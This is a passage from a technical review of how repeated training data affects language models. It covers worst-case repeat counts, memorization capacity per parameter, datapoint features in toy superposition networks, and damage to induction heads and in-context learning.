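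Leaving out the repeated tokens and training on the other 90% would have caused a drop of only about 10% by this measure. The repeated text caused the remaining 23 percentage points by making the model worse at predicting other text.

The worst-case figure was 19% for the two smallest models, 21% for the next two and 26% for the one with 153 million parameters. This rise with size is worrying, but the exact values depend on a three-constant curve fitted to six runs. The curve is off by up to about 0.015 nats on those runs, enough to move the 33% by about five percentage points.

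Regularization could matter more. Stronger weight decay reduced overfitting when Lovelace and colleagues repeated a whole corpus, and it might also shrink the peak in damage at moderate repetition. Chudnovsky and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01, a tenth of the usual setting, and Hernandez and colleagues did not vary theirs, so neither experiment tests this.

### Where the peak falls

Larger models reached their worst loss with fewer repeats of a larger pool. The peak was at about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens for the smallest model and 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens for the largest. Training length made little difference. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted this trend with a power law, in which N is the number of parameters:

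worst repeat count = 2.31 × 10^10 × N^(−0.96)

For a model with a billion parameters, the law gives about 53 repeats. A compute-optimal run would use 20 billion tokens, with 2 billion from the repeated pool, so the pool would hold about 38 million distinct tokens.

For a model with 800 million parameters, the law predicts the most damage at 66 repeats, and the older experiments by Hernandez and colleagues found it at about 100. This is a rough check, but the numbers are close given that the two teams used different text, model designs and training lengths.

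The law cannot hold for very large models. Under it, the most damaging number of repeats falls to two at about 30 billion parameters and to one at about 62 billion, but a document shown once is not repeated, so it cannot be the worst case of repetition. This happens because the most damaging pool grows almost with the square of model size, while the tenth of the training tokens that has to contain it grows only in proportion to model size. Chudnovsky and colleagues suggest that the law at large scale is a sign that memorization capacity grows faster than compute. Their fit does not quite support this, since the most damaging pool grows as compute to the power 0.93, which is faster than the number of training tokens but slightly slower than compute.

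The law also does not predict how much damage occurs at the peak, so it does not show that a few repeats will badly hurt a model with 30 billion parameters. Hernandez and colleagues similarly predicted from their fit that as few as two repeats would harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They warned that this prediction assumes a fixed 100 billion training tokens, and that longer training would probably reduce the damage.

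Experiments with deliberate, light repetition are more reassuring. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) mixed web text that never repeated with one specialized collection shown one to seven times. Loss on new text from the same field was lowest after about five or six passes for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text. When they kept the shares of mathematics and web text fixed, showing the mathematics once, twice or four times barely changed the loss on scientific papers and news.

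These results need not conflict with damage peaking at a moderate number of repeats. Unless a model has many billions of parameters, seven repeats is well below the number predicted to harm it most. In these experiments, repeating the specialized text more also gave it a larger share of training, which helps a model learn that field. When Li and colleagues held that share fixed, more unique text always gave a lower loss.

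They also found that the best number of showings rises slightly with model size if tokens per parameter stay constant, but falls if the amount of training data stays constant. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) likewise reports a lower best repeat count for larger models. It also reports that using a larger collection of somewhat lower-quality text worked better than repeating a small, strictly filtered one.

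*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) explains why small trial runs can miss the problem. If a scarce collection makes up 10% of the training mixture in both runs, a run with 100 times as many tokens as the trial must repeat the collection 100 times as often. The larger run may therefore reach the damaging range even if the trial did not.

### Copied rows in a linear regression

To test whether the peak comes from something peculiar to language models, such as how their attention works, Chudnovsky and colleagues looked for the same effect in linear regression. Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. In their setup, the correct answer depends on many inputs, but the regression can use only some of them. The others are hidden and act like noise. In a finite training set, the hidden inputs correlate with the visible ones by chance, so the weights fitted to the visible inputs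 wrongly include effects of the hidden ones.

Copying an example makes this worse because every copy contains the same hidden inputs. Suppose each row pushes an estimate up or down by one unit. The errors from ten independent rows partly cancel, and their sum has a variance of 10. Ten copies of one row all push the estimate the same way, so the variance is 10², or 100. In general, the variance grows in proportion to r for r independent rows and to r² for r copies.

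The same factor appears in the formula for expected test error:

test error = H × [1 + tr(B⁻¹ × (C₁ + r² × C₂) × B⁻¹)], with B = C₁ + r × C₂

H is the error that no regression on the visible inputs could avoid. The matrices C₁ and C₂ summarize the visible inputs of the unique examples and of the repeated examples, counting each repeated example once, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. B measures how strongly the data constrain the estimate, and it grows only linearly with r. If every copy had its own hidden inputs, r² would become r, and the added error would be tr(B⁻¹), as for ordinary data.

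The table applies the formula to a small case with 100 visible inputs, all independent and normally distributed. Of the 10,000 training rows, 9,000 are unique examples and 1,000 come from the repeated pool.

| Distinct examples in the pool | Times each appears | Approximate test error above the unavoidable level |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 100 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.0% |

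As the number of copies rises from one to 100, the repeated examples affect the estimate more and the error grows. By 1,000 copies, the regression fits the repeated example almost exactly, so extra copies change little. A single example can also distort the estimate in only one of the 100 possible directions. The middle case is worst because its ten examples have enough weight to distort the estimate in ten directions.

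A peak can therefore arise without attention, many layers or any other feature specific to language models. The regression also reproduces the peak's shift toward larger pools in models with more capacity. But with ten times as many rows of both kinds, the worst repeat count in this example would rise to about 900, whereas in the language models it hardly changed between 5 and 80 tokens per parameter. The regression also has fixed inputs, so it cannot show how repetition changes the features a neural network learns.

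### How much a model can store

To judge whether repeated text fills up a model, researchers need to measure the model's capacity. Capacity is hard to measure with ordinary text because a model can predict much of it from general knowledge. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contained 11 bits of information and each string contained 704.

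The amount memorized is the difference between two lengths:

bits memorized = bits in the data − bits needed to encode the data with the model's help

If the model gives the correct token a probability p, encoding that token takes −log₂(p) bits. This ranges from the full 11 bits for a model that has learned nothing to almost zero for one that has memorized the string perfectly. Morris and colleagues trained models on larger and larger sets of strings. The total number of bits memorized rose and then leveled off, and they took the highest total as the model's capacity. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 complete strings.

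Capacity grew almost in proportion to model size, at about 3.64 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds, because a better training method might let the model store more.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on real text and found double descent as they enlarged the dataset. Loss on new text rose as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the information exceeded that capacity. They suggest that a model that cannot store every example separately has to save space by using what the examples have in common. Research on grokking also examines this change from memorizing to generalizing.

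The capacity figure of 3.64 bits per parameter gives a rough limit on how much text a model could memorize in full. At a loss of 2 nats (2.9 bits) per token, a model has to store 2.9 more bits to predict each token with certainty, so it could memorize about 1.3 unique tokens per parameter. A model with a billion parameters could store at most about 1.3 billion tokens, compared with the 20 billion in a compute-optimal training run. The data-constrained run described earlier had three unique tokens per parameter, so even that model could not have memorized all its text, although memorizing part of it would still lower training loss.

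This calculation assumes that random strings and real text are equally easy to store, that results from small models apply to large ones, and that the model sees the text often enough. It also assumes that every parameter stores memorized text. A model needs some of its parameters for the general knowledge that brings its loss down to 2 nats, so the practical limit must be lower.

Measured capacities have been lower in other experiments. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, 2026) trained models on random facts, each linking two made-up entities. They measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger datasets, after showing each fact up to 40,000 times. Song and Ye (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, 2026) measured 0.785 bits per parameter in models with about 6,000 to 21,000 parameters, trained on random labels. They used dropout,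 which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, and strong weight decay, both of which discourage memorization.

| Measurement | Material stored | Bits per parameter | Tokens per parameter at 2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.64 | 1.3 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.04–2.19 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 | 0.3 |

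A model's capacity also depends on how many times each fact appears in training, so no single number applies to every model. Basareh and colleagues cite earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who measured 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact but only 1 bit after 100.

### Does the repeated pool fill the model?

We can use these measurements to test the suspicion that the worst pool takes up much of the model's capacity. The pool in Hernandez and colleagues' worst case contained 100 million tokens, which would take about 290 million bits to store at 2.9 bits per token. An 800-million-parameter model can hold 2.9 billion bits at 3.64 bits per parameter, so the pool would fill about a tenth of its capacity. If capacity is only 1 bit per parameter, as measured at 100 showings, the pool would fill about a third.

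The newer experiments fit the idea less well. The most damaging pool for the 344-million-parameter model had only 4.5 million tokens. That model's loss was higher, so each token would take about 4.2 bits to store, but the pool would need only 19 million bits in total. This is about 1.5% of the model's capacity at 3.64 bits per parameter, or 7% at 0.785.

A simple shortage of storage therefore seems unlikely to explain the peak, at least in that model. Storage could still be the cause if general knowledge already occupies most of the parameters, because memorizing even a small pool would then displace something useful. The regression offers another explanation, in which a few heavily weighted examples distort predictions well beyond the examples themselves. Damage to particular circuits could also make the harm much larger than the amount of stored text suggests. Hernandez and colleagues found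 disproportionate damage to induction heads, which help a model copy patterns from earlier in a text.

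## Do models short of data store examples in place of features?

Toy models short of data do store examples in place of features. A very small network trained on few examples has internal directions that represent individual examples, whereas training on many gives it directions for properties the examples share. Image generators show a related pattern, but the evidence for language models is only indirect.

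A model could recite a passage by using one neuron to detect it, but it has far too few neurons to do this for every passage. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) argues that superposition, which stores passages as overlapping directions, would need fewer neurons. The directions would not interfere, because a model never recites two passages at once. A direction that stands for one training example is a datapoint feature.

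### A network with two hidden dimensions

Henighan and colleagues tested the idea on a network from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), but limited the supply of training data. The earlier paper had demonstrated superposition in such a network with unlimited synthetic data.

Each input is a list of 10,000 numbers, one per feature. A feature has a 0.1% chance of being active, so a typical input has about ten active features and zeros everywhere else. The researchers scaled every input to length 1. The network squeezes the input x into two numbers, h, and then tries to rebuild it:

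h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a grid of weights with two rows and 10,000 columns. Wᵀ is the same grid with its rows and columns swapped, so the network compresses and rebuilds each example with the same weights. The bias b adds a learned number to each output, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x′ and x. Because h has only two coordinates, each example can be drawn as an arrow in a plane, and each feature can be drawn the same way from its column of W.

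Each of the 50,000 training updates used the whole dataset, so every model made 50,000 passes over its data. The main comparison changed only T, the number of distinct examples.

### Polygons of examples and features

With few training examples, the example vectors pointed to the corners of a regular polygon, one corner per example. The feature vectors were scattered with no clear order.

A polygon works because ReLU can remove the interference. Suppose six examples have no active features in common, and their arrows are 60 degrees apart with a squared length of 2. When the first example is the input, Wᵀh is the sum of all six stored examples, each multiplied by the dot product of its arrow with the first one. In order around the circle, the multipliers are 2, 1, −1, −2, −1 and 1. A bias that subtracts one copy of every example changes them to 1, 0, −2, −3, −2 and 0. ReLU then sets the negative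 values to zero, leaving exactly the first example.

With more examples, the arrows sit closer together, so they must be longer for the same method to work. For T examples, the squared length must be at least 1/(1 − cos(360°/T)), which is 2 for six examples and about 507 for a hundred. Henighan and colleagues note that with unlimited numerical precision, the network could memorize any number of mutually perpendicular examples. In their trained models, the arrows grew longer as the number of examples rose to about 30.

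With many examples, the network instead represented five features, arranged in a pentagon, and largely ignored the other 9,995. Those five features carry on average only 0.05% of an input's squared length, so the generalizing network's loss on new data can be only slightly below 1, the loss of a network that always outputs zeros.

Between these regimes, neither the examples nor the features formed a clean shape, and test loss peaked. This is double descent again, here as a function of dataset size.

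Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same three regimes in different places. The table compares his results with the original ones.

| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Middle regime begins | about 700 examples | about 100 examples |
| General features appear | 5,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
| Highest test loss | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |

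Neither side could explain the differences, though the original team suspected an unnoticed difference in settings. It is therefore clearer that the regimes exist than where their boundaries lie. A network with a test loss in the thousands produces wildly wrong outputs, while one with a loss of 1.01 is barely worse than a network that outputs nothing.

Marius Hobbhahn replicated most of the findings with 1,000 features, each active 1% of the time. He also found double descent with other loss functions and with an extra ReLU between the layers.

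Henighan and colleagues also found the peak in test loss in networks with more than two hidden dimensions, where training gave more consistent results. With four hidden dimensions, more passes over the training data made the peak higher, and raising weight decay from 0.01 to 1.0 removed it.

### Measuring an example's share of the space

To follow the change without relying on drawings, Henighan and colleagues calculated how much of the hidden space each example has to itself:

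Dᵢ = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

Here hᵢ is the arrow for example i, ‖hᵢ‖ is its length, and ĥᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in the same direction. The sum covers all the examples, including i. An example perpendicular to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, meaning it has a whole dimension to itself. If two examples point the same way with equal length, each has a dimensionality of one half.

For six evenly spaced arrows of length r, the angles from the first arrow are 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees. The squared cosines are 1, ¼, ¼, 1, ¼ and ¼, which add up to 3. The dimensionality is r²/(3r²), or one third, which matches the 2/6 that each example should get when six examples share two dimensions equally. In general, each of T evenly spaced examples gets 2/T.

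The same formula works for features if the columns of W replace the example arrows. As the dataset grew, the examples' dimensionalities followed 2/T at first, and later five features stood out. Those five had dimensionalities notably below the expected 2/5, probably because thousands of tiny contributions from the ignored features added up in the formula's denominator.

### When general features appear

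Jermyn tested two explanations for the switch to general features. One was that weight decay stops the network from arranging examples in ever larger polygons. If so, stronger weight decay should make general features appear at smaller dataset sizes, but it made no difference.

The other explanation was that a network has to see a feature several times, in different combinations, before it can tell that feature apart from the others. When Jermyn varied how often features were active, general features always appeared once the dataset contained each one about ten times. Hobbhahn's replication, *More findings on maximal data dimension* (2023), fits this, since its features were ten times as common and double descent came at a dataset one tenth the size. The ten-occurrence rule was less exact in networks with more hidden dimensions.

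In a follow-up, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan tried a range of learning rates and found solutions that the earlier training had missed. Memorizing gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, whereas the original networks had begun to generalize at 5,000. The confusing middle regime was partly a failure of optimization. They expect such failures to be much less common in networks with more hidden dimensions.

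At the original sparsity, 500,000 examples contain each feature about 500 times. Ordinary training therefore seems to find the general features once each has appeared ten times, before they become the best fit to the training data. This would also explain why some networks trained on 10,000 examples in the first experiments briefly learned general features and then lost them. They may have been moving toward the lower training loss that memorizing offers.

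Starting at about 1,000 training examples, the better-optimized networks also increasingly stored clusters of related examples instead of single ones. Any two inputs have about a 1% chance of sharing an active feature, so in a set of that size an average example overlaps with about ten others. A direction for a cluster whose members share a feature is partway to being a direction for that feature, so storing examples and storing features are less distinct than the polygons suggest. Anthropic describes these updates as preliminary results of the kind a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

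### Repeating one example

Jermyn also repeated individual examples in datasets large enough for general features to form. Two or three copies of an example changed little. In a dataset of 30,000 examples, one that appeared five times took one of the five places in the pentagon, leaving only four for general features. Each additional repeated example displaced another feature. When more than five examples were repeated, the network represented five of them and no general features.

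How many copies does this take? In a dataset of 30,000, each feature appears about 30 times. A single example contains about ten active features, so three copies of it offer the network about as much to reconstruct as one general feature does. For N features and T examples, the same reasoning gives a threshold proportional to T/N copies. In the larger datasets, the boundary fell at roughly

R = 0.4 × T/N

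where R is the number of copies. Smaller datasets needed more than T/N copies, which is why three were not enough in the set of 30,000. The results were noisy, and some networks near the boundary began to memorize the example and then dropped it.

Dividing both sides by T expresses the threshold as the example's share of the dataset. With 10,000 features, the threshold is about 0.004%, regardless of the dataset's size.

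In the toy network, memorized examples displace features. The same displacement was suspected in Hernandez and colleagues' language models, where memorizing a small pool of repeated data seemed to harm predictions on everything else. The toy network exaggerates the effect because it has room for only five features or examples. A network with thousands of dimensions would lose a much smaller fraction of its features to one repeated document. The toy results also don't reproduce the finding that harm is greatest at a moderate number of repeats.

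### Is a memorizing network a lookup table?

It is tempting to treat datapoint features as useless for new data, but Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, object that they "very often do" generalize. Their argument comes from linear regression. With more parameters than examples, the standard solution predicts the answer for a new case x as

prediction = x · Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y

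X contains the training examples, one per row, and Y contains their correct answers. The product x · Xᵀ measures how similar the new case is to each training example, and XXᵀ (the Gram matrix) measures how similar the training examples are to one another. The regression predicts only by comparing new cases with stored examples, yet it can predict new cases well if they resemble the stored ones. The comparison is of little use in the toy network because new inputs share almost no active features with the stored examples, far fewer than two recipe pages would share.

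Schaeffer and colleagues also explain why test loss peaks even though the toy data contain no random errors. The peak requires only that the best possible model of that kind would still make some error, and no network can carry 10,000 features through two numbers without error. Near the transition, the training data vary very little in some directions, so fitting them turns small errors into large, mistaken weights. The model then makes large errors on new inputs that vary more in those directions.

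Nor does scarcity by itself make a model keep examples separate. For linear models that generate new data, *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) derives the average cosine similarity between a generated sample and the training example it most resembles. Without regularization, it is about

√(2 ln n / n)

for n examples, when the data have far more dimensions than there are examples. The similarity is 0.30 for 100 examples and 0.04 for 10,000. A linear model blends its training examples, and it has no ReLU to clear away all but one.

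Experiments with random labels are also hard to reconcile with the lookup-table picture. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained image classifiers on data whose labels or pixels they had randomized, which left no real rule to learn. In some cases, the network needed to see each example fewer times to memorize it when the dataset was larger. This should not happen if the network stores every example independently. Networks with different random starting points also made different predictions on new images after training on the same random labels. Datapoint features might still be part of how these networks memorize.

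### Evidence from larger networks

Henighan and colleagues chose a task to make the effect extreme. Their inputs are almost always perpendicular to each other, whereas two pages of prose share grammar, vocabulary and often a subject. The network has only two hidden dimensions, so it can represent only a handful of examples or features. It uses the same weights to compress and rebuild its input, but this mainly makes the picture tidier. Henighan and colleagues say that with separate weights the inputs would not need to be of equal length, but the polygons would be less perfect. The toy network also has to reproduce its input rather than predict the next token, as a language model does.

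Models would need superposition to store datapoint features, and large language models seem to use it. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports strong superposition in these models.

Olah looked for memorized examples in a network with 512 hidden units trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Since a real image activates several features, he searched for the direction v in which each image stood out most from the rest:

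Dᵢ\* = max over v of (v · hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (v · hⱼ)²

A few images scored almost 100 times higher than typical ones, and they tended to be strange-looking digits. Olah was tempted to regard them as memorized but considered the evidence far from conclusive.

Hobbhahn reproduced the pattern but found that the curve of scores hardly changed between random initialization and the end of training. A network has memorized nothing before training, so a high score may mean only that an image is unusual. Stronger weight decay also had almost no effect, and the training images that the network misclassified were spread across the whole range of scores. Hobbhahn still thought the measure was informative, but a high score is weak evidence that the network stored an image separately.

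In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a network represents per neuron. In a network that showed grokking, this number fell sharply when the network began to generalize. We would expect such a drop if fewer general features replaced many example-specific ones, but the measure doesn't identify what the features represent.

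The best later evidence comes from diffusion models, which generate images by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) first analyzed a small denoising network with one hidden layer. They proved that if the network has at least as many hidden units as training images, and the images are distinct enough, training has a stable solution in which each unit's weights are a scaled copy of one image. A noisy version of that image then activates almost no other unit. When there are many images and few units, training has a different solution in which the units capture the main ways that similar images vary, so each image activates several units.

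The proofs show that these solutions exist but don't guarantee that training reaches them, so Zhang and colleagues also trained the network on photographs of faces. The weights stored the individual faces when there were five photographs and captured general patterns when there were 10,000. If a dataset contains both duplicates and varied images, the theory allows a mixed solution that stores the duplicates individually and generalizes on the rest, and the researchers found one in their experiments. This matches Jermyn's result, except that each stored image has its own unit instead of sharing space in superposition.

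They then examined three large pretrained models, including Stable Diffusion v1.4, which generates images from written descriptions. Memorized images produced a few very large activations, while newly composed images produced more even ones. Using the standard deviation of the activations alone, they identified 96% of memorized images in Stable Diffusion while wrongly flagging 1% of the other images. In the other two models, they identified 91% and 98% at the same false positive rate.

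The researchers also added a direction for a new style to the activations. As they increased its strength, newly composed images changed gradually, while memorized images changed little at first and then shifted abruptly.

These tests show that large image models process memorized and new images differently, which the MNIST scores could not show. They don't show that each memorized image has its own direction, because a standard deviation measures how uneven the activations are, not whether several memorized images share the same large activations.

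Zhang and colleagues suggest that their theory might also explain the sharp, localized activations that other researchers have seen when large language models recall stored knowledge. But many documents may state the same fact, so a direction that represents that fact isn't necessarily a datapoint feature.

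## Which circuits suffer when data repeat?

Repeated data seem to disproportionately damage induction heads, the circuits that copy patterns from earlier in a text. The direct evidence comes from Hernandez and colleagues, whose models lost much more of their ability to copy than of their general ability to predict text. Experiments on small artificial tasks suggest that training data with little variety can cause a similar loss even when no example repeats.

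### How an induction head copies

Suppose a passage mentions "Potters" twice, and the model reads the name as two tokens, "Pot" and "ters". At the second "Pot", the model could predict "ters" by using what followed the first "Pot". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads do this together. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in a text. At each token, it divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, then copies from the positions that receive the most.

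1. At the first "ters", a head in an early layer attends to the token just before it. This adds the information "preceded by Pot" to the representation of "ters".
2. At the second "Pot", a head in a later layer attends to positions that carry the information "preceded by Pot". Its attention therefore goes to the first "ters".
3. The later head copies "ters" from there and raises its probability as the next token.

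The later head, called the induction head, depends on the earlier one. Together they can copy any pair of tokens, even one absent from training. Olsson and colleagues argue that similar heads also complete looser patterns, and that they may account for most in-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve predictions without changing any parameters. Removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning in small models, but the evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

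To find induction heads, researchers give a model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. Because the sequence is random, knowledge stored during training doesn't help the model predict it. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of attention that it gives, at each token in the second copy, to the token that followed the same token in the first copy.

### Copying falls further than general loss

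Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by measuring loss on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, pasted 11 times in a row. When 3% of the training tokens came from a pool of data repeated the most harmful number of times, models copied only as well as models a third their size trained on unique text. Their loss on ordinary text rose no more than it would have if the models were 1.15 times smaller.

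A two-layer model failed completely at copying text when half its training tokens were repeated. Loss on a repeated paragraph normally falls with each further copy, but at the most harmful number of training repeats it did not fall at all. The same happened with only the paragraph's first 125 characters, so the text's length did not cause the failure.

Prefix matching also suffered, though less than copying. With 3% repeated data, the average score equaled that of a model 32% smaller, a factor of 1.47. Elsewhere, the paper gives a factor of 2 for the same result. Both figures are well above the 1.15 for general loss, but this evidence is weaker than the copying result because prefix matching suffered more than general loss only when the repeated share was between 3% and 20%, and the conversion from score to model size relies on a straight-line fit.

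Other abilities did not follow the same pattern. The models did disproportionately badly on Python code, which differed from the training text, mainly when 50% or 90% of the training tokens were repeats.

### Names in very small models

Hernandez and colleagues also compared predictions token by token in models with only one or two layers of attention heads. The table gives the probabilities the models assigned to the correct continuation of a name.

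| Model | Token to predict | Trained on unique text | Trained with repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | "ters" in the last three uses of "Potters" | above 97% | below 4% |
| Two layers | "ley" in the second "Dursley" | 92% | 10% |
| Two layers | "leys" in the second "Dursleys" | 44% | 4.9% |
| Two layers | "ley" in "unDursleyish" | 68% | 0.4% |

The "Potters" figures are the most dramatic, but they come from a one-layer model, and induction heads need two layers. A one-layer model copies with skip-trigrams instead. A head attends from "Pot" directly to an earlier "ters" because its weights already link the two tokens. This works only for pairs the model has learned.

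The "unDursleyish" example is closer to what damage to an induction head should look like, because the word is new and the model has to adapt a name from earlier in the paragraph. On other names, the two-layer model trained with repeats sometimes did slightly better than its counterpart, so this comparison depends on a few striking cases.

The researchers could not show how the circuit fails. They calculated how much each head contributed directly to the predictions, to see whether the induction head had become weaker or other heads were outweighing it. They found only weak signs of both. In one two-layer model, a skip-trigram head seemed to have replaced the induction head entirely.

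Before fine-tuning on Python, the model trained with 90% repeated data had a 73-fold reduction in effective size. Afterward, the reduction was 1.6-fold. The paper gives the same 1.6-fold figure for a model trained with 50% repeated data, which had performed like a model a tenth its size before fine-tuning. In one comparison, a model pretrained on repeated data lagged for several billion tokens before catching up with one pretrained on unique text. These are measurements of loss, so they do not show whether the induction heads recovered.

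### Repetition within a text helps

Induction heads copy from earlier text, which is useful when words recur within one document. Repeating whole documents during training harms these heads. Once a model has memorized a document, it can predict a name there without looking back.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, show that whether induction heads form depends on how often tokens recur within a text and how reliably the same token follows them. They trained 60 small models on artificial text, varying both factors. Induction heads formed when 10% of tokens were recurrences and 90% of those had the same successor. They did not form when the two percentages were swapped, although 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases.

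Other researchers have used the training data to control copying directly. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes an experiment in which Wang and Murfet gave some tokens more weight when training a 3-million-parameter model. Induction heads formed earlier, later or not at all, depending on which tokens they chose. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) deliberately repeats sentences within a text to train models to retrieve earlier information.

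Repetition across training examples can also help at first. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied a task in which a model must learn to attend to one relevant token. Training makes little progress until the model's attention begins to favor that token. If a share p of the examples use the same relevant token, and each token is a list of d numbers, theory predicts that the length of this initial plateau is proportional to

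1 / √(p² × d + (1 − p)²)

When d = 64 and half the examples share a token, the plateau is about a quarter as long as it is without repetition. The benefit also appears on test data without the repeated token, but it is temporary. Later learning is slower, and more realistic models start to overfit.

The timing suggests that the induction heads in Hernandez and colleagues' models formed normally and deteriorated later. Aoyama and colleagues found that the point at which the heads form depends on batch size B (the number of sequences in each training update) and context length C (the number of tokens in each sequence), but not on model size:

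training tokens when heads form ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

This fits models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. For batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 0.8 billion tokens. In a run of 100 billion tokens, a document shown 100 times would have appeared only about once by then, too seldom for the model to have memorized it. Hernandez and colleagues did not report how prefix matching changed during training, so this is an inference.

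### Too few tasks, without repeated examples

Would a model also fail to learn a general method if its examples were all new but too similar? Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested this with small regression problems. Each training sequence contained up to 16 pairs of an input x, which was a list of eight numbers, and an answer y:

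y = w · x + noise

The eight weights in w defined a task, and the transformer had to predict each answer from the pairs before it. The researchers drew w from a fixed list of M tasks but generated new inputs and noise every time, so only the tasks repeated.

There are two good ways to estimate w from the pairs seen so far. One treats the problem as one of the M known tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs better:

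w_est = Σ pᵢ × wᵢ, with pᵢ ∝ exp[−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²]

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. This memorizing method gives the lowest possible training loss, but it does badly on a task that isn't on the list. The other is ridge regression, which works for any task:

w_est = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X holds the inputs seen so far, y holds their answers, and I is the identity matrix.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing method and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more sequences from the same tasks moved the model away from ridge regression. Above that threshold, more sequences moved it closer, even though memorizing would have achieved a lower training loss.

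A standard run used 128 million sequences, so with 32,768 tasks the model saw each task about 3,900 times and still learned the general method. In this setting, the number of different tasks mattered more than how often each was repeated. Stronger weight decay lowered the number of tasks needed to learn the general method. Making a small transformer deeper or wider raised it, which suggests that a model with more capacity needs more variety before it generalizes.

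The threshold of 32,768 tasks is hard to apply to language. Raventós and colleagues note that nobody knows how to divide a text corpus into tasks and count them, so we can't use the threshold to determine how varied a corpus should be.

### In-context learning can appear and then fade

A general method can also disappear after a model has learned it. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed eight labeled images followed by one without a label. Three of the eight always belonged to the same class as the last image, so the model could copy their label. Each class kept the same label throughout training, so the model could also memorize the pairings.

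To find out which method the model used, the researchers gave it sequences in which they had replaced the labels with 0 or 1 at random. Only in-context learning could then beat the 50% accuracy expected by chance. In models trained on 1,600 classes with 20 images each, accuracy on this test rose and later fell, while training loss kept improving. An earlier experiment with the same settings missed the fall because it stopped after 500,000 updates, whereas most of the new ones ran for 50 million.

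Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning reached a higher peak and faded more slowly when the training data had more classes. They compared two datasets of 256,000 images, one with 12,800 classes of 20 images and the other with 1,600 classes of 160. Making some classes much more common than others also delayed the fading, but an extreme imbalance prevented in-context learning from appearing. A moderate penalty on large weights prevented the fading throughout training. The fading runs in the opposite direction to grokking, in which a model that has memorized its training examples later learns a general solution.

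Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer one explanation for both the fading and the effect of task variety. They model a transformer's predictions as a weighted average of a memorizing method and a general one:

log(weight on memorizing / weight on general method) = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔC

N is the number of training updates, ΔL is how much lower the training loss is with the memorizing method, and ΔC is how much more complex that method is. The constants α and γ are fitted, as is a third constant within ΔC. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the model generalizes. The loss term grows with N, so memorizing can take over later. Setting the two terms equal gives the time of the switch:

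N\* = [ΔC / (γ × ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

Training on more tasks makes memorizing more complex and usually reduces its advantage in training loss, so the model switches to memorizing later. If α were 0.5, doubling ΔC/ΔL would make the general method last four times as long. With only three fitted constants, the formula closely matched transformers' predictions on regression, classification and a task about drawing balls from urns.

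Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens above the threshold. In the urn task, models drifted slowly toward memorizing even when there were many tasks, which suggests that the threshold may partly depend on when training stops. Raventós and colleagues had trained small transformers for four times as long and found no change in the threshold. Both could be right, because the results come from different tasks and the switch to memorizing may take far longer than four times the original run.

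The effect of model size is also unsettled. Wurgaft and colleagues found that models memorized more when they widened the layers that process each token separately. Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning faded more slowly when they widened the representation passed between layers.

### The circuit behind the fading

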